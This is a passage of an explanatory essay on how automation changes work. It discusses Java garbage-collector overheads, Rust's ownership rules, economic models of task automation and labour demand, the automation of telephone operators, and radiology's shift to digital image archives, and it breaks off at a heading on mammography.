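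Programmers had nonetheless stopped checking the collector's decisions long before. The contract covers only which objects a collector may reclaim, so a collector can follow it perfectly and still use a lot of time or memory.

### Why so few people noticed

Blackburn, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Java Performance Analysis*, repeated the measurement on OpenJDK 21 with 22 programs and heaps from one to six times the minimum. Serial, the oldest of the five collectors, dates from 1998 and did best, but it still added at least 15% to processor time. The newer collectors added more, up to 63% with generous heaps, and with small heaps processor time rose to as much as 17 times the baseline.

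The percentages depend heavily on the programs and the processor. Cai and colleagues had found only 4% for Serial with a large heap. Both studies found that newer collectors use more processor time, which is more certain than the exact percentages.

Blackburn and colleagues were struck less by the overheads than by how they had "largely gone unnoticed". They blame the habits of their research community, including their own. Researchers often tested a collector with only one heap size, which hides the tradeoff between memory and time. They also measured elapsed time rather than total processor time across all cores. With the database Cassandra and a heap of at least four times the minimum, every collector added only modestly to elapsed time. But at three times the minimum, the G1 collector, Java's default, used 60% more processor time, and others more than doubled it. The collectors ran on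 cores that Cassandra left idle, so much of their work did not add to elapsed time. Those cores had no other work on the researchers' computer, but a company that rents out computing could use them for something else, and on a phone the extra work would drain the battery.

Another reason is that when people stop doing a task by hand, they also lose the ordinary way to measure the machine's overhead. The Service Bureau Corporation could compare the Fortran compiler's programs with hand-written ones because its staff wrote both. Nobody writes a second version of a Java program that frees memory by hand, so Hertz and Berger needed a simulator to replace that comparison, and Cai and colleagues had to estimate the overhead from the collectors themselves.

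Engineers accepted collectors with higher overhead because they wanted shorter pauses. Shenandoah and ZGC, the two newest designs in these studies, move objects while the program is running, so they need a check each time the program follows a pointer, in case the object has moved. Zhao and colleagues report that programs typically read pointers more than ten times as often as they write them, so these *read barriers* add considerably more overhead than write barriers.

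Short pauses do not guarantee quick responses. Zhao and colleagues ran the search engine Lucene with a heap only 1.3 times the minimum. Shenandoah's typical pause was 0.1 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 for G1. But the slowest 1% of searches took at least 78 milliseconds with Shenandoah, compared with 12 with G1. Lucene also answered only 15,000 searches a second with Shenandoah, compared with 112,000 with G1, because Shenandoah could not keep up with the rate at which Lucene created objects. When the researchers gave Shenandoah ten times the minimum memory, Lucene answered 170,000 searches a second, and the minimum time for the slowest 1% fell to 10.8 milliseconds. Shenandoah therefore suited users with plenty of memory.

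Zhao, Blackburn and McKinley designed a rival collector, LXR, so they had an interest in showing other collectors' weaknesses. According to Inside Java's *Dissecting the CPU-Memory Relationship in Garbage Collection*, OpenJDK 26 lets Java programmers directly measure one part of the overhead, the processor time the collector uses.

### What programmers still have to understand

Most Java programmers can ignore these details most of the time, but they have to deal with them when something goes wrong. Li (2025) warns in *Understanding JVM Garbage Collector Performance* that collectors can fail in "very unintuitive ways".

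Pauses are the oldest of these leaks in the abstraction. A program that stops for several seconds, as McCarthy's did, still gives the right answer but is useless for controlling a machine or playing a video game. Modern pauses usually last milliseconds, but even these matter when a game has to draw 60 pictures a second, which leaves less than 17 milliseconds for each.

Programmers also have to tune the collector by choosing among several designs and setting the size of the heap. A setting that suits one program may be poor for another. Cai and colleagues changed only the heap size because they regarded tuning as an open-ended problem. Bruno, Ferreira and Wrigstad (2023) propose a simpler control, in which the programmer would state what share of processor time the collector may use and the system would adjust the heap to match. Someone would still have to choose that share, but an employer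 could do so from the electricity bill instead of having to choose a number of megabytes.

Finally, a program can leak memory even with a perfect collector. This Java code keeps a list of the reports a user has opened:

```java
static List<Report> opened = new ArrayList<>();

void show(Report r) {
    opened.add(r);     // nothing ever removes r
    display(r);
}
```

The variable `opened` lasts as long as the program does, so the program can always reach every report in the list. The collector must keep them all, even if no later line uses them. The collector is working correctly, and the mistake is the programmer's. To prevent such mistakes, programmers have to remember which parts of the program still hold a pointer, much as they did in C. Hertz and Berger observed that Java programmers commonly set a variable to `null`, meaning that it points to nothing, when they have finished with an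 object, and the two researchers compared this to freeing memory by hand.

These errors are usually milder than those in C. A forgotten pointer wastes memory, but it doesn't let one part of a program overwrite another's data.

### Rust: checking before the program runs

For a long time programmers had to choose between the overhead of a garbage collector and the dangers of freeing memory by hand. The language Rust offers another option. Its compiler works out where to free memory and rejects a program if it cannot show that this is safe.

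Every value in Rust has one *owner*, normally a variable. When the part of the program that contains the owner ends, Rust frees the value's memory. If the programmer assigns the value to another variable, ownership moves to that variable, and the compiler rejects any later use of the old one. Other parts of the program can *borrow* the value through a reference. Any number of them may read it at the same time, or a single one may change it, but no reference may outlast the value.

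These rules stop the dangling pointer from the C example:

```rust
let r;
{
    let name = String::from("Ada");
    r = &name;           // r borrows the text
}                        // name ends here, so its memory is freed
println!("{}", r);       // error: r has outlasted name
```

The Rust program does not compile, whereas the equivalent C program might compile, pass its tests and fail a year later. Because the Rust compiler checks memory use in advance, no collector has to search memory while the program runs, so there are no collection pauses.

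Rust programmers must decide which part of the program owns each value and arrange the code so that the compiler can confirm it. Some safe designs fail this check, especially those in which objects point to one another in a circle, as E and F do. A programmer can then use reference counts or mark a section `unsafe`, which permits some operations that the compiler cannot verify. Rust therefore automates the freeing of memory but leaves programmers with more of the planning than Java does.

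Google has published the best figures on what this achieves. They cover *memory-safety* bugs, which include dangling pointers and errors such as writing past the end of a block. In its Android operating system, these bugs fell from 76% of all security vulnerabilities to 24% in six years as developers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages (Google, 2024). The number of bugs fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), and their share dropped below 20% for the first time in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025). The memory-safe languages include Java and Kotlin, which have garbage collectors, so the decline is not due to Rust alone.

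Vander Stoep also compares Rust with C and C++. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Google's historical data for C and C++. An estimate from a single bug is very uncertain, and people have had far longer to find faults in the older code. But even if nine more bugs were found, the rate would be 2 per million, still 500 times lower. The one bug was in `unsafe` code, which made up about 4% of the Rust.

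At Google, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and engineers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google had expected greater safety to slow its engineers down. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers, which makes the comparison fairer, although the engineers may have chosen Rust for different kinds of work. If the result holds, the attention that Rust requires at the start is partly offset later, when reviewers no longer have to look for errors that the compiler has excluded.

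### Who moved up and who stayed below

Application programmers moved to higher-level work. They stopped writing instructions to free memory, and they could also design programs differently. In C, a programmer who writes a routine that returns a block of memory must agree with everyone who uses it on who will free the block. A garbage collector removes the need for that agreement, so programmers can combine code written by strangers with much less risk. Hertz and Berger count this among the main benefits of garbage collection, and it may matter more than the typing saved.

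Operating-system developers mostly kept using lower-level languages. Vander Stoep explains that they need close control of the hardware and predictable timing, so in Android, Java and Kotlin can complement languages such as C++ and Rust but not replace them.

A much smaller group builds the collectors. McCarthy's description took about a page, but McKinley, in *System Design and Innovation*, puts the G1 collector at 53,000 lines of code, Shenandoah at 33,000 and ZGC at 66,000. Blackburn and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole OpenJDK system contains 12 million lines and took 3,193 person-years to develop.

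LXR's designers worked on it for about five years. In October 2025 they reported that an improved version nearly halved the overhead of garbage collection and outperformed G1 by more than 10%. Few application programmers could save a company that much by tuning their own code, and a better collector would benefit every program that used it. But the new LXR was not yet in production. Its designers had found that replacing such a central part of a working system was an organisational problem as well as an engineering one.

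## What decides whether automating a task raises or lowers demand for the workers

Compilers and garbage collectors took tasks away from programmers, but the number of programmers kept growing. In the United States, it rose from near zero around 1950 to millions today, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Computers also took tasks away from American bookkeepers, but their number fell by almost a third between 1980 and 2018. Economists have several models to explain this difference, most of which start by dividing jobs into tasks.

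### The task model of work

In the task model, producing anything requires a set of tasks, and an employer gives each one to a person or a machine. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used this model to explain how computers had changed American jobs since 1960. They argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules, whether mental or manual, and make workers more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and at complex communication.

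Their data supported this. Industries that computerised came to need less routine work and more non-routine mental work. Autor and colleagues estimated that such changes explained 30 to 40% of the shift in demand towards workers with a college education between 1970 and 1998. More than half of the shift they traced to computers happened within occupations that kept the same name, so a count of job titles would have missed most of it.

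Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the model further in papers from 2018 onwards. They distinguished three effects of automation, all of which appeared when Fortran arrived. The *displacement effect* is the loss of work people used to do, such as choosing machine instructions. The *productivity effect* is the extra demand for people in the remaining tasks because the product is cheaper, as when General Motors' staff wrote larger programs. The *reinstatement effect* is the creation of new tasks for people, such as maintaining the compiler. Displacement reduces demand for workers, and the other two effects may or may not make up for it.

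### A rule for total hours

A short formula combines displacement and productivity. Suppose a free machine removes a share s of the hours workers spend on each unit of output, such as a program or a scan report. Each unit then takes (1 − s) times as many hours as before. If the price is proportional to the cost of labour, it also falls to (1 − s) times its old level.

How much more customers buy depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, e, which is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If e stays the same all the way down, the quantity changes by a factor of (1 − s)^(−e). Total hours are the hours per unit multiplied by the number of units, so they change by a factor of

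(1 − s) × (1 − s)^(−e) = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

Suppose workers used to spend 100 hours producing 100 units, and the machine removes 40% of the hours per unit:

| Elasticity | Hours per unit | Units sold | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 129 | 77 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 167 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 215 | 129 |

Total hours fall when the elasticity is below 1 and rise when it is above 1. The share of work that the machine removes affects the size of the change but not its direction. When total hours rise, people often call it Jevons' paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

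Narayanan and Kapoor put the elasticity of demand well above 1 for software and well below 1 for food. People eat roughly the same number of calories however cheap food becomes, so farms that bought machines needed far fewer workers. The amount of software produced has grown a millionfold, and a modern car contains about a hundred million lines of code. This growth makes a high elasticity plausible but does not measure it, because computers also became much cheaper over the same period and the internet created new uses for them. Demand for software would have grown even if programming had cost the same as before. Elasticity can also fall as a market fills up, so past growth is an uncertain guide to what will happen when programs become cheaper again.

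### When the price does not follow labour cost

The formula assumes that the machine is free, that wages are the whole cost of the product and do not change, and that competition forces producers to pass on the entire saving. These assumptions seldom all hold. A more general version uses the new price as a fraction of the old one, p, and total hours then change by a factor of (1 − s) × p^(−e). With the same machine, which removes 40% of the hours per unit, and invented figures for the other costs, 100 hours become:

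| Case | New price (old = 100) | Hours at e = 0.5 | Hours at e = 1 | Hours at e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is free, wages are the whole cost | 60 | 77 | 100 | 129 |
| Machine costs a tenth of the old price | 70 | 72 | 86 | 102 |
| Machine is free, wages are 30% of the price | 88 | 64 | 68 | 73 |
| Price is fixed | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A costly machine displaces as much work as a free one but lowers the price less. At an elasticity of 1.5, total hours fall once the machine costs more than about 11% of the old price. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies because they are good enough to replace workers but save too little to create much new demand.

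The case in which wages are 30% of the price matters for radiology because the price of a scan also covers the scanner, its operators and the building. If radiologists' time is a small part of the cost, saving even a lot of it hardly changes the price. With the table's figures, total hours would stay at 100 only if the elasticity were about 4.

Where a government or insurer fixes the fee, the saving goes to whoever employs the workers, and customers have no reason to buy more. If everyone who wanted the service at that fee was already getting it, hours fall by the full 40%, whatever the elasticity of demand. If patients are waiting because there are too few doctors, the doctors can keep working the same hours until they have cleared the queue.

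The formula also leaves out new tasks. Suppose the machine removes 40% of the hours per unit but checking its output adds back 10%, for a net saving of 30%. If wages are again the whole cost, checking raises total hours from 77 to 84 at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 1.5, it lowers them from 129 to 120, because checking raises the price and customers buy less. New tasks increase total hours more reliably when they produce something customers will pay extra for.

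### When every task has to go well

When a machine takes over part of a job, the remaining work may become more valuable. Michael Kremer showed why in a 1993 model in which a single failed step ruins the whole product. The model is named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Autor, in a 2015 passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), concludes that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

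Suppose a product works only if three steps all succeed, and each succeeds 90% of the time. Then 72.9% of the products work, and training the person who does the last step to succeed 95% of the time raises that by about 4 percentage points. If machines do the other two steps with 99% success, the same training adds 4.9 points, so an employer has reason to pay about a fifth more for it.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this model. Someone who no longer does one task can spend longer on the others and do them better. Suppose a worker has 10 hours for two tasks. The quality of each task is the number of hours spent on it divided by 10, and the quality of the product is the two task qualities multiplied together. If the worker spends five hours on each task, the product's quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine that does one of the tasks with a quality of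 0.4 is worse at it than the worker, who reached 0.5. But the worker can now spend all 10 hours on the other task, which raises the product's quality to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. An employer who compared the worker and the machine on that one task alone would have rejected a useful machine.

Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income, because the remaining tasks become *bottlenecks*, the steps that limit the whole result. They conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers will lose their jobs. The argument does not hold when machines can do the bottleneck tasks too.

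Links between tasks can also work against people. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist could ask an AI system to find the data, analyse them and draft the report in one go, and check only the draft. A person might analyse the data better, but would have to check what the AI had found first and hand the work back afterwards. The AI may therefore get a task that a person does better simply because it lies between two tasks that the AI does well.

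Whether checking only an AI's final draft saves time over checking each step depends on how reliable the AI is. Suppose the AI produces a draft in three steps, its work costs nothing, each check takes 10 minutes, and the AI redoes any work that fails a check. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, checking every step takes about 32 minutes on average, and checking only the final draft takes about 12. If each step succeeds half the time, checking every step takes 60 minutes and checking only the draft takes 80. An employer might therefore see little benefit from several improvements in AI and then reorganise a whole job after the next one.

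The calculation, like the model, assumes that checking the final draft takes no longer when the AI has also done the earlier steps. This is doubtful for work such as data analysis, where a well-written report can be based on the wrong data.

Demirer and colleagues tested the model with records of how people use AI and descriptions of business processes that list the steps in order. AI did consecutive steps much more often than would be expected by chance. When similar steps occurred in several processes, AI was more likely to do them where it also did the neighbouring steps. Among processes with the same share of steps suited to AI, AI did fewer of those steps when they were scattered. The share of a job that AI could do is therefore a poor guide to how much of it an employer will hand over, which may be more or less than that share.

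Bottlenecks are already moving in scientific research. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research, but many also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had sped up tasks such as computation and writing more than experiments, and scientists also spent substantial time verifying what AI produced. In the O-ring model, the bottleneck in experiments makes good experimenters and laboratory time more valuable. Whether it also creates more jobs for experimenters depends on whether anyone pays for the additional experiments.

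### Which tasks the machine takes

So far, we have assumed that removing an hour of any task has the same effect. But pay and employment also depend on whether the machine takes the expert or the routine part of a job. Autor and Thompson describe how bookkeepers became fewer and better paid, while stock clerks became more numerous and worse paid. They looked for the same pattern in 303 American occupations.

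They compared official descriptions of each occupation from 1977 and 2018. The wording had changed almost everywhere, so they used software that measures how close two descriptions are in meaning to decide which tasks had disappeared, which had stayed and which were new. To estimate how much expertise a task required, they looked at the words in its description. They counted a word as a sign of expertise if it is rare and used mostly in one field, such as masonry or ornithology. This measure is crude, but it did predict which occupations paid more.

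Pay rose and employment fell where automation removed the less expert tasks, and the opposite happened where it removed the expert ones. Separately, occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank. Autor and Thompson interpret a change in the number of tasks as a change in demand for the workers, and a change in expertise as a change in how many people are qualified to do the job. In the same data, 64.5% of the tasks removed were routine and 75.6% of those added were abstract, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*.

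Autor and Thompson's model assumes an elasticity above 1, which rules out a fall in employment caused by customers having had enough. But under the formula for total hours, an elasticity below 1 would also have reduced the number of bookkeepers, even without a shortage of qualified people. The rise in bookkeepers' pay fits a shortage better, since weak demand would normally hold pay down. However, average pay also rises if the least qualified bookkeepers lose their jobs first, so figures for a single occupation cannot show which explanation is right.

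Fortran took over a task that had required experts, and more people could then program, as the theory predicts. But professional programmers moved on to larger systems that required a different kind of expertise, so they did not fall to the level of the new entrants.

### Experts who see only the hard cases

Experts may also keep the difficult part of a task while someone else does the easy part. Luis Garicano modelled this arrangement in 2000 as a *knowledge hierarchy*. Less expert workers see every problem first, solve the common ones and pass the rest to an expert. The expert then works only on problems that need their knowledge, although explaining each one takes time. Vara's system, which reports only clearly normal mammograms, puts a machine at the lower level.

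Suppose an expert works 480 minutes a day and can handle 40 hard cases at 12 minutes each. If the level below sends the expert 10% of cases, one expert is enough for 400 cases a day. If a better machine sends only 5%, one expert is enough for 800. Each expert's knowledge then serves twice as many customers, which can raise the expert's pay, but the employer needs fewer experts unless the number of cases doubles. The cases that still reach the expert may also be harder on average. If they take 24 minutes each, one expert is again enough for only 400 cases.

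Less expert workers are at greater risk. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) includes a case in which the top job survives because its tasks are hard to separate, while the junior job that involved the automated task disappears. The profession then appears to have moved up to higher-level work, much as radiology did when speech recognition took over its typists' work.

### Whether jobs divide into tasks at all

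All these models start with a list of tasks, and Narayanan has questioned whether such a list can describe a job. In a June 2025 post, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, he wrote that radiologists had embraced AI and that their number was growing, although as far as he could tell nobody had identified a task that radiologists did better than AI. In the fuller quotation in Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2*, he credits the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell with the explanation that the hardest parts of a job to automate may lie at the boundaries between tasks, which a list of tasks leaves out.

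Narayanan asks readers whether they could divide their own job into well-defined tasks such that automating every task would automate the whole job. He suspects most would say no but find the idea plausible for other people's jobs, which they understand less well. If he is right, AI test scores provide very little evidence about which jobs AI will replace, because tests require precisely specified tasks, and much of the difficulty of a job comes from tasks that aren't precisely specified.

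Second Thoughts lists other explanations for the growing number of radiologists. Perhaps only a few hospitals use AI heavily. Radiologists may be better than AI at some messy tasks that no study has examined, probably because they are hard to study. Regulation and resistance to change may protect radiologists' jobs. Or cheaper reading may have increased the demand for scans. One of the site's writers thinks this demand is probably inelastic, but it grew considerably after hospitals replaced film with digital images. With so many possible causes, the growth of one profession is weak evidence that the task model is wrong.

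A stronger reply adds the difficulty of separating tasks to the model. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) agree that adding up the tasks AI can do is not enough, because employers pay for jobs, not tasks. The effect on workers depends on how much it costs to split up a job. In a *weak bundle*, an employer can give one task to AI and hire a person for the rest. The person's job becomes narrower, and if demand for the product is inelastic enough, the worker loses out, as in the ordinary task model. In a *strong bundle*, separating the tasks would cost too much, so AI helps the worker do the whole job better without replacing them. The boundaries between tasks that Narayanan describes would be one reason a bundle is strong.

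The formula for total hours also works without a list of tasks. A hospital can measure s by timing how long its radiologists take per scan before and after introducing a machine, including anything they do between tasks. But it can do this only once the machine is in use. Narayanan's objection therefore weakens forecasts based on test scores more than it weakens explanations of what has already happened. A bundle that is strong today can also become weak if employers find a new way to organise the work.

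### What happened to telephone operators

Telephone operators are a useful test because a machine took over the main task of a large occupation and the effects had decades to appear. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by plugging cables into a switchboard, and the job was among the most common for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the country's telephone network, so callers could dial local numbers themselves.

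The change was slow, although inventors had built automatic switches in the late nineteenth century. In a separate study of AT&T, Feigenbaum and Gross found that connecting calls was tied to so many other parts of the business that the company could not easily replace that task by itself. Operators once made up over half of AT&T's workforce, and automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets. The operators' work was what Garicano and colleagues call a strong bundle until AT&T redesigned the system around the new switches.

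AT&T automated its telephone exchanges in different cities at different times. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses this to compare outcomes for young women in cities after the change with outcomes in cities that still had operators. A national trend such as the Depression would affect both groups, so it was less likely to distort the result. The comparison leaves out any effect that reached all cities alike, such as jobs making switches for the whole country.

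Automation eliminated most of the operators' jobs. The formula gives this result when s is close to 1, even if cheaper calls attract many more callers. Suppose the switch removes 95% of an operator's time per call and operators' wages are half the price of a call. At an elasticity of 1.5, people make more than two and a half times as many calls, but operators' total hours still fall by 87%. The elasticity would have to be above 4.6 to keep their hours from falling. Because the price of a call also covers wires and exchanges, it cannot fall by nearly as large a percentage as the labour per call.

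Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those before them. Feigenbaum and Gross found that other employment had grown enough to make up for the lost jobs. Some of the growth was in middle-skill office jobs, and some was in lower-skill service jobs. Part of it came from the reinstatement effect, the creation of new kinds of jobs, but these were in other occupations.

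Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow them from one census to the next, because most women changed their surname when they married. Ten years later, operators in cities that had automated were more likely than operators elsewhere to be in a lower-paid occupation or to have stopped working. Experienced operators had spent years on skills that few other employers needed, whereas later entrants could prepare for an office job from the start.

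## Radiology's earlier machines: digital images and computer-aided detection

Two machines changed radiologists' work before today's AI. Digital archives took over finding and displaying images, and most American hospitals adopted them between 2000 and 2008. Computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious places on an image, spread almost as widely in breast screening, but radiologists still had to do all the reading.

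### From the request to the signed report

A radiologist's work begins when another doctor requests a scan, perhaps for a patient who has had a cough for months. The radiologist or a colleague checks that the scan can answer the doctor's question and decides how to do it, including whether the patient needs contrast. A radiographer operates the scanner. The radiologist then examines the images, compares them with earlier ones, decides what any abnormality probably means and dictates a report. After correcting the report, the radiologist signs it and becomes responsible for its contents. If the finding is urgent, the radiologist also phones the doctor who requested the scan.

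Radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time reading images, according to a 2012 study cited in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. They also supervised examinations, taught, and discussed results with other doctors. A reader of the article objected that the total time included meals, as well as teaching and procedures that not every radiologist does, so a typical radiologist probably spends a larger share of working time on images.

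### What the archive took over

A *picture archiving and communication system*, or PACS, stores digital images and displays them on any connected screen. The physician Robert Wachter writes in *Has Technology Ruined the Radiology Profession?* (2015) that 8% of American hospitals had one in 2000 and more than three-quarters did by 2008.

Before digital archives, when an X-ray showed a small lump in the lung, the radiologist first asked for earlier films, because a lump that had stayed the same for years was very unlikely to be cancer. But the films might be lost, locked up or at another hospital. Wachter and his colleagues failed to find them more than half the time, and patients frequently had unnecessary biopsies as a result. With a digital archive, radiologists can usually open an earlier image from the same hospital with a click.

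Machines took over image retrieval in most hospitals, but staff sometimes still had to work around the system's limits. Georgiou, Prgomet and colleagues (2015), in *The impact of a health IT changeover*, interviewed staff at a Sydney hospital that installed a new archive in November 2010. The archive could not build three-dimensional views from thin CT slices, so radiologists did this on an older workstation and wrote the report on a separate computer. The two machines were not linked, and radiologists described catching themselves reporting on one patient while looking at another patient's images. The new software also lacked the old system's function for calling porters, so staff kept a spreadsheet and telephoned instead.

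### Whether radiologists became faster

Going filmless raised radiologists' productivity at one hospital within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT, according to Works in Progress. Works in Progress identifies the hospital as Vancouver General, but it was probably in Montreal, because *RIS-PACS integration delivers improved interpretation, reporting times* (Ridley, 2003) gives the same two figures for a research team led by Luigi Lepanto of the University of Montreal Hospital.

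Lepanto, Paré and colleagues (2005) gave an early account of the results in *Dictation Turnaround Time and Productivity Following PACS Implementation*. They used records of about 20,000 examinations to compare the three months before the archive arrived with the three months after and with another three months a year later. The number of chest X-rays reported per full-time radiologist rose by 4% at first and by 27% after a year. For MRI scans of the spine, which use magnetic fields instead of X-rays, productivity fell by 5% at first but was 16% above its starting point after a year. For CT scans of the abdomen, the team reported a gain after a year of 46% in this paper and 98% in its later journal article.

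Both CT figures are weak evidence about the archive, because the hospital introduced multi-slice CT, which records several slices at once, at about the same time. The researchers also measured productivity by counting examinations per radiologist and did not time the reading. A faster scanner that let a hospital do 40 CT scans a day instead of 20, with the same number of radiologists, would double this measure even if each scan took just as long to read. The 27% figure for chest X-rays is more believable, since they were not taken on the new scanner.

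Works in Progress also reports that the typical wait for a finished X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 for emergency patients who went home, and from 84 to 35 for those admitted to hospital. These figures come from Georgiou and colleagues' study in Sydney, which compared March and April 2010 with the same months of 2012. Emergency doctors could already view X-rays on a screen before the new system arrived, although they generally preferred film, so the hospital did not change directly from film to digital images. The new system also brought speech recognition, which the researchers thought had probably caused the improvement. Over the same two years, the number of full-time radiologists rose from 8.3 to 10.7. For CT scans of patients who went home, the wait was 19 hours in both periods.

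The hospital usually sent treating doctors a provisional report within an hour, so they did not wait three days for an opinion. The longer times are for the final report.

Elsewhere the improvement was smaller or did not last. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study quantifies report turnaround and productivity improvements under PACS* describes a five-year audit in which the average time from patient registration to an available report fell from 6.8 days to 5 for plain X-rays and from 4.1 to 3.1 for other scans. Georgiou and colleagues cite another study in which the median time fell from 23 hours to 13 but was back at 22 a year later, possibly because the people who had introduced the system had returned to their old duties.

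### How much of the growth in scans came from archives

Works in Progress reports that imaging per 1,000 insured patients in the United States rose by 60% from 2000 to 2008, and that no radiologist lost a job because of the change to digital images. It argues that long waits for results discourage doctors from ordering scans, so demand rose when the waits got shorter.

The 60% may come from a study described in AuntMinnie's *Rate of imaging utilization in emergency room escalates*. That study covers the same years, but only emergency department patients with Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. Counts of other kinds of imaging differ widely. Health Imaging's *AJR* reports that imaging other than plain X-rays grew among Medicare patients by 4.1% a year from 1998 to 2005 and 1.4% a year from 2005 to 2008. That is about 27% between 2000 and 2008. Outpatient visits with a CT or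 MRI scan rose by 86% over the same years, from 64.3 to 119.6 per 1,000 people, according to *National trends in advanced outpatient diagnostic imaging utilization*.

Use of the newer scans grew fastest. From 2000 to 2005, radiologists' plain X-rays and mammograms per Medicare patient increased by 9%, while CT increased by 69% and MRI by 82% (Diagnostic Imaging, *Cardiac CT will propel self-referred utilization up*). In one large health plan, CT doubled and MRI tripled between 1997 and 2006, and *Rising use of diagnostic medical imaging in a large integrated health system* (2008) found that these scans added to the older examinations rather than replacing them.

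The timing of this growth does not match the spread of archives well. CT and MRI use grew by about 6% a year for more than a decade, much of it before most hospitals had an archive, and growth then slowed to between 1% and 3% a year while archives were still spreading, as AuntMinnie's *Health Affairs* reports from a study by David Lee and Frank Levy. By 2016 imaging rates had fallen to about their 2003 level, according to AuntMinnie's *New study confirms stabilization of imaging use*, although hospitals had not gone back to film.

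Doctors also had other reasons to order scans. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found that scans in doctors' own offices rose from 58% to 64% of Medicare's imaging spending between 2000 and 2006, and that doctors were earning a growing share of their Medicare income from imaging. Vijay Rao, who led the emergency-department study, pointed to defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. MIT News also links the later slowdown to changes in insurance.

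*Implementation of computerised physician order entry (CPOE)*, the most direct test, compared a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service that installed a digital archive with three that did not. The share of inpatients who had a CT scan rose by 2.1 percentage points in the trust with the archive and by 3.0 points in the others. The trust with the archive also repeated fewer X-rays at outpatient appointments, perhaps because doctors could find the earlier images. A single trust is a small sample, but if archives were the main cause of the growth, one would expect CT use to have risen more in the trust that installed one.

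Archives probably did more to help radiologists keep up with the extra scans than to create the demand for them. That demand still mattered for jobs. Lee and Levy observed that hospitals need fewer radiologists when they do fewer tests (Diagnostic Imaging, 2012).

Radiologists spent some of the time they saved reading more cases. Wachter writes that insurers and Medicare noticed the efficiency gain and cut the fee for each reading, so radiologists had to read more to earn the same. One radiologist told a researcher that they had 70% more cases than ten years earlier and were "fried" by the end of the day.

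### Reading the body in slices

CT and MRI, the scans whose use grew fastest, also required different knowledge. A plain X-ray flattens the whole depth of the chest into one picture, so the radiologist must work out which overlapping shape is the rib and which is the lung behind it. CT and MRI show thin slices instead. Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that radiologists' expertise shifted towards cross-sectional anatomy and combining views from several directions, while some of the skills for reading plain X-rays became less important.

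The archive made this kind of reading practical. Wachter recalls that an early CT scan might consist of 12 slices, each covering a quarter of an inch of the body, whereas newer scanners can produce more than 50 slices per inch. That would be too many images to hang on Maskell's light boxes. On a screen, radiologists can also change the contrast to examine bone, lung or muscle in turn.

Wu points out that CT and MRI mostly gave radiologists more to interpret, whereas AI can begin to do the interpreting. A radiologist who lost some skill with plain X-rays had usually gained another way to see the same part of the body. If AI takes over interpretation, radiologists may gain nothing similar to replace the skills they lose.

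### The end of visits to the reading room

When images were on film, other doctors usually had to go to the radiology department to see them. *Does improved access to diagnostic imaging results reduce hospital length of stay?* describes a Norwegian hospital where doctors did this until May 2005, when the hospital installed an archive that made each image available throughout the building within five minutes.

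After the Baltimore veterans' hospital went filmless in the mid-1990s, in-person consultations about general radiology examinations fell by 82%, according to Wachter. Doctors had visited the radiology department to see the film and talked with radiologists while they were there, so the consultations declined without anyone deciding to end them.

At these meetings, the treating doctor could ask how sure the radiologist was, and students could watch an expert reason aloud. The radiologist learned things about the patient's condition that the written request might not mention. A radiologist in Sydney told Georgiou and colleagues that such conversations often brought new clinical information, and that this "does change your interpretation". The journal article *Radiology reporting* adds that radiologists learned from regular contact what each referring doctor needed from a report.

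The 82% figure counts only in-person visits, so it overstates the loss wherever doctors telephoned instead. Some Sydney staff thought communication had improved, because two doctors in different places could now discuss the same image. Others worried that treating doctors would act on their own reading of an image without waiting for the report. Wachter says that many specialists do this, and that some open the report only when a case puzzles them.

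Radiologists also lost control over who saw the images. Once hospitals could send images anywhere to be read, hundreds of American hospitals began using radiologists in places such as Zurich and Singapore to cover night shifts. *Automated Diagnosis* (2018), a sociological study of the profession, describes each wave of digital technology as a new division of tasks that allowed other groups to challenge radiologists' expertise.

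All this was part of the archive's downside, but it would appear as a gain in the number of reports per radiologist, because radiologists can report more scans when nobody interrupts them.

### Marks on a mammogram

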